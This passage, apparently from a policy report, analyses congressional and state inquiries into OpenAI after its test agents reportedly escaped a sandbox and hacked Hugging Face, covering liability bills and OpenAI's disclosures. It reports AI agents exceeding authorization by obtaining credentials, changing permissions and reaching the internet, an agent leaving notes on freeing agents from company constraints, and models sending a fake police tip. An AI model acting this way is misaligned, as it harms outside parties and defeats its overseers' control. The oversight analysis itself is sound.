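Hobbhahn recommended preserving readable reasoning and monitoring models more closely during training, testing and deployment. He also wanted "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development and internal use. Apollo evaluates models and could benefit from such a rule, but embedded researchers would have fixed the main weakness of METR's investigation, which began only after the damage and depended on OpenAI for its data. Had they been at OpenAI in May or June, they might have seen the message board before the attack, although some of OpenAI's own staff saw it and the tests continued.

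### Ohm on liability and intent

Hawley had asked in his letter who is liable when AI goes rogue, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the fullest answer at the hearing. He said that under existing law, someone harmed by an agent could already sue in state law for negligence or a defective product, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices. Ohm praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as flexible enough to cover new situations. But he told Liu that without new legislation the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

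Ohm also saw a role for criminal law, but said that hacking statutes could be of limited use in some cases because they require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders. The Hugging Face breach looks like one of those cases.

Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The act already lets victims sue violators, but they must first show a violation, which raises the problem of intent again.

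Ohm also recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Liu and LaCasse say the proposal would cover serious physical injury and death, and Liu adds damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not what Ohm meant by critical infrastructure, so his rule might well not cover the case that prompted the hearing.

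Hawley seemed to favor a broad version of the same idea, telling the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." But he also spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way", and the bill he had announced the day before would make developers liable for reckless design. Recklessness is a different standard from strict liability, under which a court would not need to know who at OpenAI had heard about the message board by July 7. If the court had to decide whether OpenAI was reckless, that would be one of the main questions, and the internal communications Hawley had requested would be the best evidence on it.

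The remaining witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, added nothing about OpenAI, but his testimony was the closest to the disaster management subcommittee's usual work. He spoke mostly about people who use AI to attack, rather than agents that escape control. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily inventing new methods. In one attack, on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system steered the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette warned that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, and he asked for a clearer federal point of contact during attacks.

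### How the senators divided

Hawley was at odds with much of his own party. The day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had met privately with AI executives, and the White House announced that the executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Hawley accused the companies of wanting to write their own regulations and seeking an exemption from antitrust law. He said that when executives admit their product is out of control, their next words are "But we're not responsible for it". He was more cautious about extinction than in his letter, saying he was unsure whether AI would go that far and that rogue cyberattacks worried him deeply.

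The other Republicans who spoke mostly stayed closer to Trump. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards but opposed slowing down, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ashley Moody of Florida focused more on practical measures, asking the witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting.

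Democrats generally wanted mandatory standards. Kim said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments, and he thought understanding of this was growing. Blumenthal promoted the bill he had introduced with Hawley to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. But Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the full committee, shared some of the Republicans' worry. He described policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place", because American companies could lose ground if they slowed down and China did not.

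Gallego doubted that China would be so permissive, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so tightly. This is a good reason to expect Beijing to restrict how people use agents, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow the research that makes them more capable, which is what worried Ernst and Peters.

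The China argument also applies to some proposals much more than others. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development to something like 10%, from what he put at around half for OpenAI and Anthropic. That would slow American companies by design, although he argued that it would help slow China's progress too. Requiring companies to report incidents would slow them only a little. Liability falls somewhere in between, since the threat of lawsuits could make companies more careful about which tests they run and how.

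### The documents due the next day

Press coverage of the hearing does not appear to mention any senator bringing up the documents OpenAI was due to give Hawley the next day, or threatening to subpoena the records or Altman. The session lasted about two hours, so a passing remark could have gone unreported.

One reason not to press the matter was that OpenAI was not yet late. Hawley had scheduled the hearing before the records were due. Investigators usually prefer to get the records first and then question executives about them, because it is much harder to give a vague answer about a message when a senator is holding a copy. Without the records, the senators could have asked Altman who approved the July 7 restart but would have had little evidence to check his answer against.

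The hearing also gave some indication of how much support Hawley could expect if OpenAI refused. Enforcing a subpoena would take a vote of the full Senate, so he would need other Republicans, and Scott and Ernst had just stressed the importance of keeping up with China. But they were talking about regulation, and a senator who opposes new rules for AI companies could still want to know how one company lost control of its agents.

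## Whether OpenAI met the October 1 deadline

It is unclear whether OpenAI met the October 1 deadline. As of early December 2026, neither the company nor Hawley appears to have published a reply, released any documents or said whether OpenAI complied. A company spokesperson spoke of working "constructively and proactively" with Hawley on legislation, in a statement Roll Call published after Altman did not attend the September 30 hearing. The statement does not show whether OpenAI planned to send Hawley all, some or none of what he wanted.

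### Why the silence proves little

If OpenAI had delivered thousands of pages to Hawley on October 1, the public might well not have heard about it. Companies normally answer congressional document requests by having their lawyers send the material to committee staff, without announcing it. The staff have no duty to publish the material or even confirm that they have it. Outsiders cannot force the release of the records, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, and the Senate normally keeps its committees' records closed for at least 20 years.

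Both sides could have had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI was facing a new lawsuit over the breach, and anything it published could have become evidence. An investigator may want to withhold documents until he can question the people who wrote them.

The deadline was also more flexible than it looked. Companies usually negotiate with congressional staff over whose messages to search and for which dates, then hand over the results in batches (a "rolling production"). Hawley had allowed 22 days, which is not long to collect several teams' messages from late May to July and have lawyers check them, and staff often grant more time. OpenAI could therefore have missed October 1 with Hawley's consent, or met it with a short letter promising documents later. In either case, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI had complied.

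Hawley is not known to have complained that OpenAI ignored his questions, which may make an outright refusal slightly less likely. He had just told a hearing that Altman had turned down his invitation, and complaining about the questions too would have been an easy way to get more publicity. But this is weak evidence, because the midterm elections were a month away, he had a bill to promote, and an evasive reply is harder to denounce than no reply.

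### Casar's 23 questions

The best evidence of how OpenAI handles this kind of request is its exchange with House Democrat Greg Casar. On August 10, Casar and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 questions, many in several parts, and asked for answers by August 24. They also asked OpenAI to publish its logs.

Casar sent two other letters that day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that one went to Anthropic and that Casar used the other to ask House Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies under oath. Democrats could not schedule such a hearing themselves. Johnson was not an obvious ally, because he had met Altman in June and called it a very good, productive meeting.

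The 23 questions covered much more than the July breach. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported on August 4 that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorized actions involving real outside accounts during its tests. Irregular, a company that evaluates OpenAI's models, had found another case in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access to it. Casar and his colleagues asked how many times in the past year any model in use inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorized limits, for instance by obtaining credentials it hadn't been issued or changing its own permissions. They also asked about two Reuters reports on OpenAI's earlier tests. One described cases of disconnected monitoring systems, and the other described an agent that had left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints.

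Some of the House members' questions bore on the recklessness that Hawley later alleged. The members asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of such an incident, and when it first learned that its models could get out of a sandbox. They asked which rules determined when staff had to tell the company's leaders about an incident, and whether staff had followed those rules in July. They also raised OpenAI's decision in February to release, without certain safeguards, a model that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had left out the safeguards on the grounds that the model could not act on its own over long periods, though it acknowledged that same month that it lacked robust tests for that ability.

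### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) cites Casar's office and dates the reply to September 2, but Casar wrote that day about an "August 31st response", so the earlier date is probably right. He did not complain about the delay. His office may have agreed to it, or he may have cared more about the content.

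Most of what OpenAI reportedly told Hawley directly concerned the future. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company wrote that its engineers were developing a way to shut AI systems down automatically. The company also said it would monitor more closely which tools its models used and what steps they took, and that it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. This answers the question of what OpenAI was doing to prevent another incident, but not the request for a guarantee.

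The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already described the shutdown plan in its own report, as the last stage of a system that would respond more strongly to more serious misbehavior. Until that system was ready, an automated alert would page researchers and security engineers, who would pause the activity themselves unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

That rule would probably have made a difference in June, because it would apparently have required the staff who responded to the June 27 alarm to pause the run. They knew that the scanning was real and which test it came from, but they still advised against stopping the run. The reply is therefore some evidence that OpenAI had understood what went wrong, but in it the company did not tell Casar who had made the decision in June or why.

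Members of Congress had meanwhile proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let U.S. officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. OpenAI was offering to build its own kill switch. The proposals differ over who decides when to shut a model down, which matters a lot if the company's staff are inclined to let a test continue.

### What it referred to other documents

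For much of the rest, OpenAI directed Casar to its own published accounts and the outside investigators' report. Casar notes that OpenAI also cited technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the Artifactory package service.

Referring Casar to the published accounts was a fair answer, because they cover most of his questions about the timeline, including when the agents reached the internet, when they entered Hugging Face's systems and when OpenAI first contacted the company. The accounts also explain what the agents were after and state that OpenAI's automated monitors were not running on these tests.

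But OpenAI had written some of those documents and set the limits of others. It referred Casar back to the August report, so any question it had avoided in August stayed unanswered.

### What it withheld

The logs were the clearest omission, and Reuters confirmed that OpenAI had not included any. Neither Reuters nor Casar mentions OpenAI giving a reason for withholding them, but some are easy to guess. Raw transcripts of a hacking test may well contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. They also contain the models' unedited reasoning, which OpenAI has generally kept from the public since 2024, partly to protect it from competitors.

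OpenAI could say that it had shown a large set of transcripts to outside experts instead. Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was "not public release". He is right, although there are ways to check a company's account without putting everything online. For example, OpenAI could have offered the logs to congressional staff in confidence. Nothing reported about the exchange suggests that it did, or that Casar asked it to.

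Casar also listed nine subjects that he said OpenAI had left unanswered. Besides the gaps that were already apparent at the start of September, they included:

- the cases of disconnected monitoring systems, which he said no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied
- how often models in use inside the company had exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone
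- whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorized action the models took, and how it could tell
- whether it would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before it had safeguards that ruled out a repeat

He introduced these as examples, so other questions may have gone unanswered too, such as whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

The complaint about the missing numbers is the most serious, because a count of earlier escapes would show how much warning OpenAI had. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar objected that it declined to describe or count them. The charge that OpenAI declined to describe them is a little unfair, since the August report does describe the May 26 breach and the events of late June, but OpenAI had not given a total. The complaint about the guarantee is the weakest, because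 no developer could honestly promise that such an incident would never happen again.

Casar also noted that OpenAI had not named any law enforcement or government agency that it had informed, though it may still have informed one. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to The Next Web, it is unsettled whether that duty covers a model that OpenAI used only internally. The office does not publish the reports it receives, so OpenAI could have reported the breach there without Congress knowing.

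### OpenAI's side, and a comparison with Anthropic

In a September 10 statement that ABC News carried from the Associated Press, OpenAI defended itself by saying it had already investigated the breach and published a detailed report. That defense is fair but limited. By the end of August, OpenAI had disclosed far more than the law required and had let outsiders examine some of its most sensitive records.

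OpenAI also compares reasonably well with Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Representative Casar's office, shows that he called both companies' replies insufficient, faulted both for withholding logs and accused both of not taking the incidents seriously enough. But he told only Anthropic that it had failed to fully answer a majority of his questions, so OpenAI's answers seem to have been somewhat fuller.

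Casar gave OpenAI until September 15 to answer the August questions in full. It is not clear whether the company did.

### How far the exchange applies to Hawley

OpenAI probably did not ignore Hawley. It had replied to Casar and other House Democrats, who had no subpoena power, and it had more reason to answer a Republican chairman who could issue subpoenas. If the reply to Casar is a guide, a first reply to Hawley may have described some new safeguards and included a set of links but few internal records.

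Casar's experience is weak evidence of whether Hawley got documents, because the two men asked for different things. Casar wanted OpenAI to publish its logs, whereas Hawley wanted it to give records to his subcommittee, which is a much smaller step for a company worried about trade secrets. Hawley also wanted internal communications. Casar had asked what people at OpenAI knew but had not requested their messages, so his experience does not show whether the company would hand them over.

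Hawley may also have received a reply that he has not published. The public knows about the August 31 reply to Casar because his office posted and criticized it within two days. If Casar had kept it private, his request might look as unanswered today as Hawley's does.

### The House briefing and Blumenthal's deadline

The earliest of these requests was also the easiest to satisfy, because it was only for a briefing. It came from Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) announced the request on August 3 and says they wanted the briefing as soon as possible.

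It is not clear whether the briefing for Ogles and Ramirez took place. OpenAI said at the end of September that it had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress, and the briefing could have been one of them or could have come earlier. Companies tend to prefer briefings to document requests because they can choose who speaks and don't have to leave any documents. Ramirez also signed Casar's letter, ten days after she and Ogles had written. She may still have been waiting for the briefing by then, or may have had it and wanted the answers in writing.

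Blumenthal's September 24 deadline would have been a more revealing test of whether OpenAI was willing to tell Congress things it had not told the public. OpenAI could not have answered all seven of his questions with links, because it had published little or nothing about some of the subjects, such as the German website and rejected safety recommendations.

No such reply appears to be public. Blumenthal spoke at Hawley's hearing six days after his deadline, but Roll Call mentions no complaint from him about missing answers. He may have received a reply and kept it private, agreed to wait, or chosen to spend his few minutes promoting his bill instead.

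Casar's second deadline, Blumenthal's and Hawley's all fell within 16 days, and all three men asked about many of the same events. OpenAI's lawyers would have wanted the answers to match, since the offices could compare them. If OpenAI answered Hawley's questions in writing, it probably told him much the same as it told anyone else who got a reply. This reasoning doesn't extend to the internal documents, because only Hawley is known to have asked for a broad set of them.

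### Hawley's 2025 demand over chatbots and children

Hawley had sent OpenAI a similar request a year earlier. On September 18, 2025, as chairman of a Judiciary subcommittee, he demanded all communications about chatbot policies from OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta and Snap. Two days earlier, parents had testified to the subcommittee that chatbots had harmed their children, some of whom had died by suicide. He gave the companies until October 17, a week longer than he would allow OpenAI in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

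More than a year later, no account of what OpenAI gave Hawley seems to have surfaced. That earlier request is the closest precedent for the 2026 one, because Hawley asked OpenAI for internal records both times, and public silence followed in both cases. The precedent shows that such silence can last long after a deadline, but not whether OpenAI complied.

The 2025 letter shows how a company could have complied without the public knowing. Senator Hawley's office published the text, in which he invited companies with proprietary or confidential material to discuss "an appropriate confidentiality agreement" with his staff. Press accounts of the 2026 letter do not mention a similar offer, but OpenAI's lawyers would have known to ask for one.

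More is known about Meta, which Hawley had begun investigating a month before he wrote to the others. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to testify, as Altman would in 2026. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a secondhand account, Meta turned over some material but missed the deadline for full compliance, and Hawley responded by publicly raising the possibility of subpoenas. Meta then began producing documents on its risk assessments and safety reviews, but senators criticized the documents as incomplete.

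If that account is right, Hawley was willing to complain publicly when a company fell short. He has no known complaint about OpenAI from either year, which may mean the company sent him enough to satisfy him. In 2025, it could also be because he was concentrating on Meta, his original target.

Meta's example is also a reason not to read too much into the date. Companies that produce documents in batches tend to start with the least sensitive, such as written policies, and leave internal messages until last. Even if OpenAI sent Hawley a first batch on October 1, that batch may not have included anything its staff wrote between the alarm on June 27 and the restart on July 7.

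## What the subcommittee and Hawley did after the deadline

On October 1, the day OpenAI's answers were due, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the people who build and run AI agents liable when the agents hack someone. The bill was not part of the investigation, but it is Hawley's best-documented step after the deadline.

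It is unclear whether the investigation itself went any further. Hawley is not publicly known to have sent OpenAI a follow-up letter, issued a subpoena, held a second hearing, produced a staff report or made a referral for prosecution between October and early December 2026. He does not appear to have announced an end to the investigation, so it has probably not formally closed.

A letter or subpoena, or a reply from OpenAI, could have gone unnoticed, but a second hearing would be much harder to miss because the Senate announces hearings in advance. Senate rules do not require an investigation to end with a report or a vote, and many stop when the chairman moves on to something else.

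Hawley had a new reason to continue. In late September Nextgov, which also published *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), reported in a headline that OpenAI agents had accessed Census data. The census is one of the three subjects in his subcommittee's name, so this episode fell much more clearly within its remit than a break-in at a private company.

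### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley had said on September 29 that he planned such a bill, and the October 1 announcement added its name and a Democratic partner. The two senators may not have formally introduced it. Graham wrote that they had, but LaCasse mentions only plans to do so. The senators' press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced", perhaps deliberately, since Hawley's office used "introduce" in the titles of its releases on two earlier AI bills. None of these accounts gives a bill number.

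A Chinese-language news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the main provisions. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

- Someone who operates an agent would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly letting it cause hacking damage or losses in a reckless way.
- A developer would face the same liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.
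- The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could pursue operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking crimes.

Secondhand accounts of the bill's wording differ. Roll Call reported that the bill would make AI companies liable for "reckless design". But a developer who "should have known" something and failed to take "reasonable" precautions is negligent, which is easier to prove than recklessness. If 葉's description is accurate, the bill is tougher on developers than Hawley's own summary suggested. The operator provision is also hard to interpret, because knowing that harm will happen is different from recklessly ignoring a risk of it. Some of this may be due to translation.

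Existing law already punishes a person who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage in doing so. But prosecutors have to show that the break-in was intentional, which is difficult when an agent acts unprompted. The bill would apparently let them rely instead on the carelessness of the people behind the agent.

Two other bills are easy to confuse with this one. Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, it would classify AI systems as products, so people could sue over a harmful chatbot as they would over a defective toy. It grew out of concern about children and isn't specifically about hacking. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted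 responsibility. DWT (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Warner cited the Hugging Face breach when he presented it, but the bill's full title refers to access, "gatekeeper exchange" and "nondiscriminatory transfer", which sounds more like competition policy.

### How the bill would apply to the breach

Prosecutors almost certainly could not use the bill against OpenAI for the July breach. The Constitution forbids Congress to make conduct criminal after the fact, and courts assume that new civil liability applies only to later events unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If enacted, the bill would matter for the next such case.

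OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so both sets of rules would have applied to it. It could not have denied knowing that its models could hack, because the purpose of the tests was to measure that ability.

A case against OpenAI as the developer would therefore have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could have pointed out that it ran the agents in a sandbox, that they escaped through previously unknown flaws, and that on July 5 it took the package service offline and revoked their credentials. A prosecutor would have answered that staff left the agents with administrator access for a week after the June 27 alarm, and that the company restarted the tests two days after learning how far the agents had got.

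The missing monitors are probably the strongest evidence against OpenAI. The company was already using such monitors on much of its other work, so it would be hard to argue that they were too much to expect.

The operator rule would have been harder to apply. If it requires proof that someone knew the agents would attack outsiders, OpenAI would probably not have been liable, because the published accounts do not show that anyone foresaw the attack. If ignoring an obvious risk is enough, the outcome would have depended on what the staff who handled the June and July warnings understood.

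OpenAI's defense that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board might not have helped it much. Some courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Under that approach, OpenAI knew about the board from May. Other courts are more skeptical. In a 2010 civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., worried that the approach could make a company liable for what its employees had each known innocently.

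Hugging Face would have had little trouble showing a loss. Under current law, a victim usually needs at least $5,000 of losses in a year to sue, and the cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts toward that total. Hugging Face's clean-up, which included replacing stolen credentials, would have qualified.

葉 reports that Murphy said executives whose products cause damage could go to prison. A prosecutor would need to connect a particular person to a particular failure, and OpenAI did not say in its August report which executives, if any, knew about the June alarm.

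### The case for the bill

The best argument for the bill is that current law may leave a gap. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent's actions could be a crime if a person had carried them out, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarizes a Bloomberg report in which Weil and other legal experts discussed the problem. Weil's warning fits criminal law much better than it fits the Hugging Face case, where it is a little too broad because state law already allowed a negligence suit.

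The experts also found it unclear whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it. This question didn't arise in July because OpenAI was both, but it would if a hospital's or a bank's agent broke into another company. The bill would set separate tests for developers and operators, which would at least give courts a starting point.

Senators at the September 30 hearing also argued that civil and criminal penalties would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. This seems plausible for the failures in the breach, most of which were cheap to fix. Turning on existing monitors, for example, costs little compared with a lawsuit or prosecution.

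The Trump administration has unintentionally made an argument for the bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, say that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But for lawsuits to keep companies careful, victims have to be able to win under the law, so Hawley and Murphy could reasonably say that they are trying to make the administration's policy work.

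The administration also tried persuasion. On October 9 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents involving their models and fix any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. Stanciuc quotes the group's warning that delays and a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but mentions no penalty.

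### The objections

The objection about competition with China, which several Republicans raised at the hearing, is weaker against this bill than against proposals to slow AI research. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so a careful company could keep improving its models as fast as before, though it would have to spend more on containment and lawyers.

A more specific version of the objection deserves to be taken seriously. Some of China's best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and users can strip out their safety restrictions. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security firm, got the Kimi K3 model from China's Moonshot AI to produce plans for cyberattacks and other violence. An American prosecutor would struggle to punish Moonshot, so in practice the developer rule would fall mostly on American companies. The operator rule would still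 cover anyone in the United States who recklessly set a Chinese model loose.

American developers of open-weight models could also have a serious problem, because they can't switch off a model after people have downloaded it, and it is unclear whether safeguards that a user can remove would count as reasonable. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that open-weight models help defenders and increase transparency. Criminal liability for what strangers do with a model could discourage companies from releasing one almost as much as a ban would.

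The difficulty of proving intent is usually an argument for the bill, but the bill's solution, making executives criminally liable if they "should have known" what an agent could do, is also its most controversial part. Federal criminal law rarely sends people to prison for carelessness. The main exceptions are in fields such as food and drug safety. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, but that was a misdemeanor and he paid a small fine. Sending an AI executive to prison under the bill's standard would go well beyond that. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping "should have known" for civil suits and requiring recklessness for crimes.

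The bill could also discourage developers from testing their models and disclosing accidents. Testing a model for hacking skills creates proof that the developer knew about them, and a frank accident report gives prosecutors much of their case. OpenAI might have published a much less detailed report in August if its executives had faced possible charges. The "should have known" standard reduces the incentive to avoid testing, since a developer could not protect itself by remaining ignorant, but it does not encourage disclosure. Some leniency for companies that report incidents promptly would help, although no account of the bill mentions such a provision.

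The provision giving state attorneys general a role may be the hardest one to get the White House to accept. Normally only federal prosecutors can bring federal criminal charges, so it may be meant for civil suits. Either way, the provision would keep the administration from protecting a company simply by declining to act. States have shown they are willing to act on their own, as California did when it sued OpenAI over the breach in November.

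OpenAI's view of the bill is unclear. The company had been asking for federal legislation since September 9, the date of Hawley's letter, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, set out its policy. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes four parts to that policy: mandatory national safety requirements, supportive state laws, industry standards and global standards. None of them covers who pays when an agent causes damage.

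### Rival and related proposals

Within a week of Hawley and Murphy's announcement, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft liability bill called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, a suit by Hugging Face would have been much simpler, because Hugging Face would not have had to establish what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27 or July 5. The CLAIM Act would also give developers less credit for taking precautions than the Hawley-Murphy bill would.

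Hawley's other main proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is meant to find dangers before they cause harm. It would have the Department of Energy set up a program to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these include loss of control, a foreign adversary using a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labor market. This is a very broad list for one department, and the last three are much harder to test for than hacking.

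The breach exposes a gap in this bill, which would apply to developers before they deploy a system. The agents escaped during OpenAI's internal testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so a requirement to test models before release might never have applied to it. Extending the bill to internal use would close the gap, but it would also involve the government far more in the companies' daily research.

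Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and his co-sponsor, Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote by mid-September. The majority leader, John Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule, was negotiating a competing AI safety bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People involved called that bill the only realistic chance of passing safety legislation before the election.

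By December, Congress was also considering broader proposals for regulating the most advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the closest to Hawley's interests. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the newsletter Transformer. It is unclear whether Hawley supports it or either of the other major proposals, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. He would have obvious reasons to like the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, but he might prefer his own bill.

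### What the Democratic majority means for the inquiry

Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate after winning it in the November elections. If he stays on the subcommittee, he may become its senior Republican. He could keep writing to OpenAI but could no longer schedule a hearing or start the subpoena process.

Any of Hawley's bills that Congress has not passed will die when the current Congress ends on January 3, and he and his co-sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The AI Agent Accountability Act may do better in the next Senate, where Murphy will be in the Democratic majority. But it would probably still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature.

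OpenAI never had a legal duty to answer Hawley's letter, so no duty to answer the remaining questions expires in January. The new chair can repeat the request, narrow it or drop it. If Hawley did issue a subpoena, it might remain in force after January, because the Senate considers itself a continuing body, with only about a third of its seats up at each election. The Supreme Court relied on that idea in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), when it allowed a Senate inquiry to continue after the Congress that began it had ended.

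The subcommittee should still have anything OpenAI has handed over. Under the Senate's rules, committee records belong to the Senate, not the chairman, and the committee's members have a right to see them. The new chair should therefore be able to find out quickly whether OpenAI met the October 1 deadline, even if the public cannot.

As the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey is the most likely successor, though Democrats could reassign seats in January. He appears sympathetic to the inquiry's aims. At the hearing he said that lawmakers needed to make sure the companies' promises were "not just empty declarations". It is unclear whether he has said he would continue Hawley's investigation. His remarks were mostly about future rules, and a new chair with limited staff could prioritize writing those rules over establishing who approved a test in July.

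Blumenthal may be the more determined investigator. In 2025 he was the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the panel that pursued Backpage. If he becomes its chair, he could subpoena answers to his seven voluntary questions, along with the internal messages he did not request in September. That panel has more experience with long disputes over documents than Hawley's, and it can investigate almost any subject.

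Democrats also won the House, so OpenAI could face questions there too. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power. LaCasse reports that Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California were leading the effort and that the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. The main obstacle was that Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI might not want to give up jurisdiction. Even without a new committee, Democratic chairs could demand the logs that OpenAI refused to give Casar in August.

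## What lawsuits and later disclosures revealed

California has made more of OpenAI's answers public than Hawley has. In November 2026, the state disclosed that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the closest thing on record to an answer to Hawley's question about other incidents. The internal messages he asked for, which could show who let the tests continue and why, do not appear to have become public.

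### California's subpoena

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He had announced a formal investigation of the breach earlier that month. The subpoena was served on the day of Hawley's hearing and the day before his deadline, but the two offices are not known to have coordinated.

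The Next Web reported that by the time Hawley wrote his letter, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation. The August subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to appear with the records listed in the subpoena, and defined the company to include its officers, board members and subsidiaries. It is unclear what OpenAI gave Alabama.

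The demands to preserve evidence also help Hawley. A company that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant records, and a court can penalize it for destroying them. The messages from May to July should therefore still exist, regardless of what OpenAI sent to the Senate.

Bonta could also enforce his subpoena more easily than Hawley could have, because a California attorney general can ask a state judge to order compliance without a legislative vote.

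Even so, Bonta's office complains that OpenAI gave it only public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, OpenAI had given the state no internal messages by mid-November.

The state's lawyers had a reason to make OpenAI look uncooperative, and seven weeks is not long for a large document production. But their description closely matches how OpenAI responded to Casar in August, when it mostly referred him to material it had already published.

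That also makes it somewhat less likely that Hawley received the internal messages, since OpenAI had apparently withheld them from Bonta, who could sue the company. The comparison is imperfect because anything OpenAI gave Bonta could become evidence in a case seeking penalties, whereas Hawley could not fine the company and might have agreed to keep its records confidential.

### What the state's complaint adds

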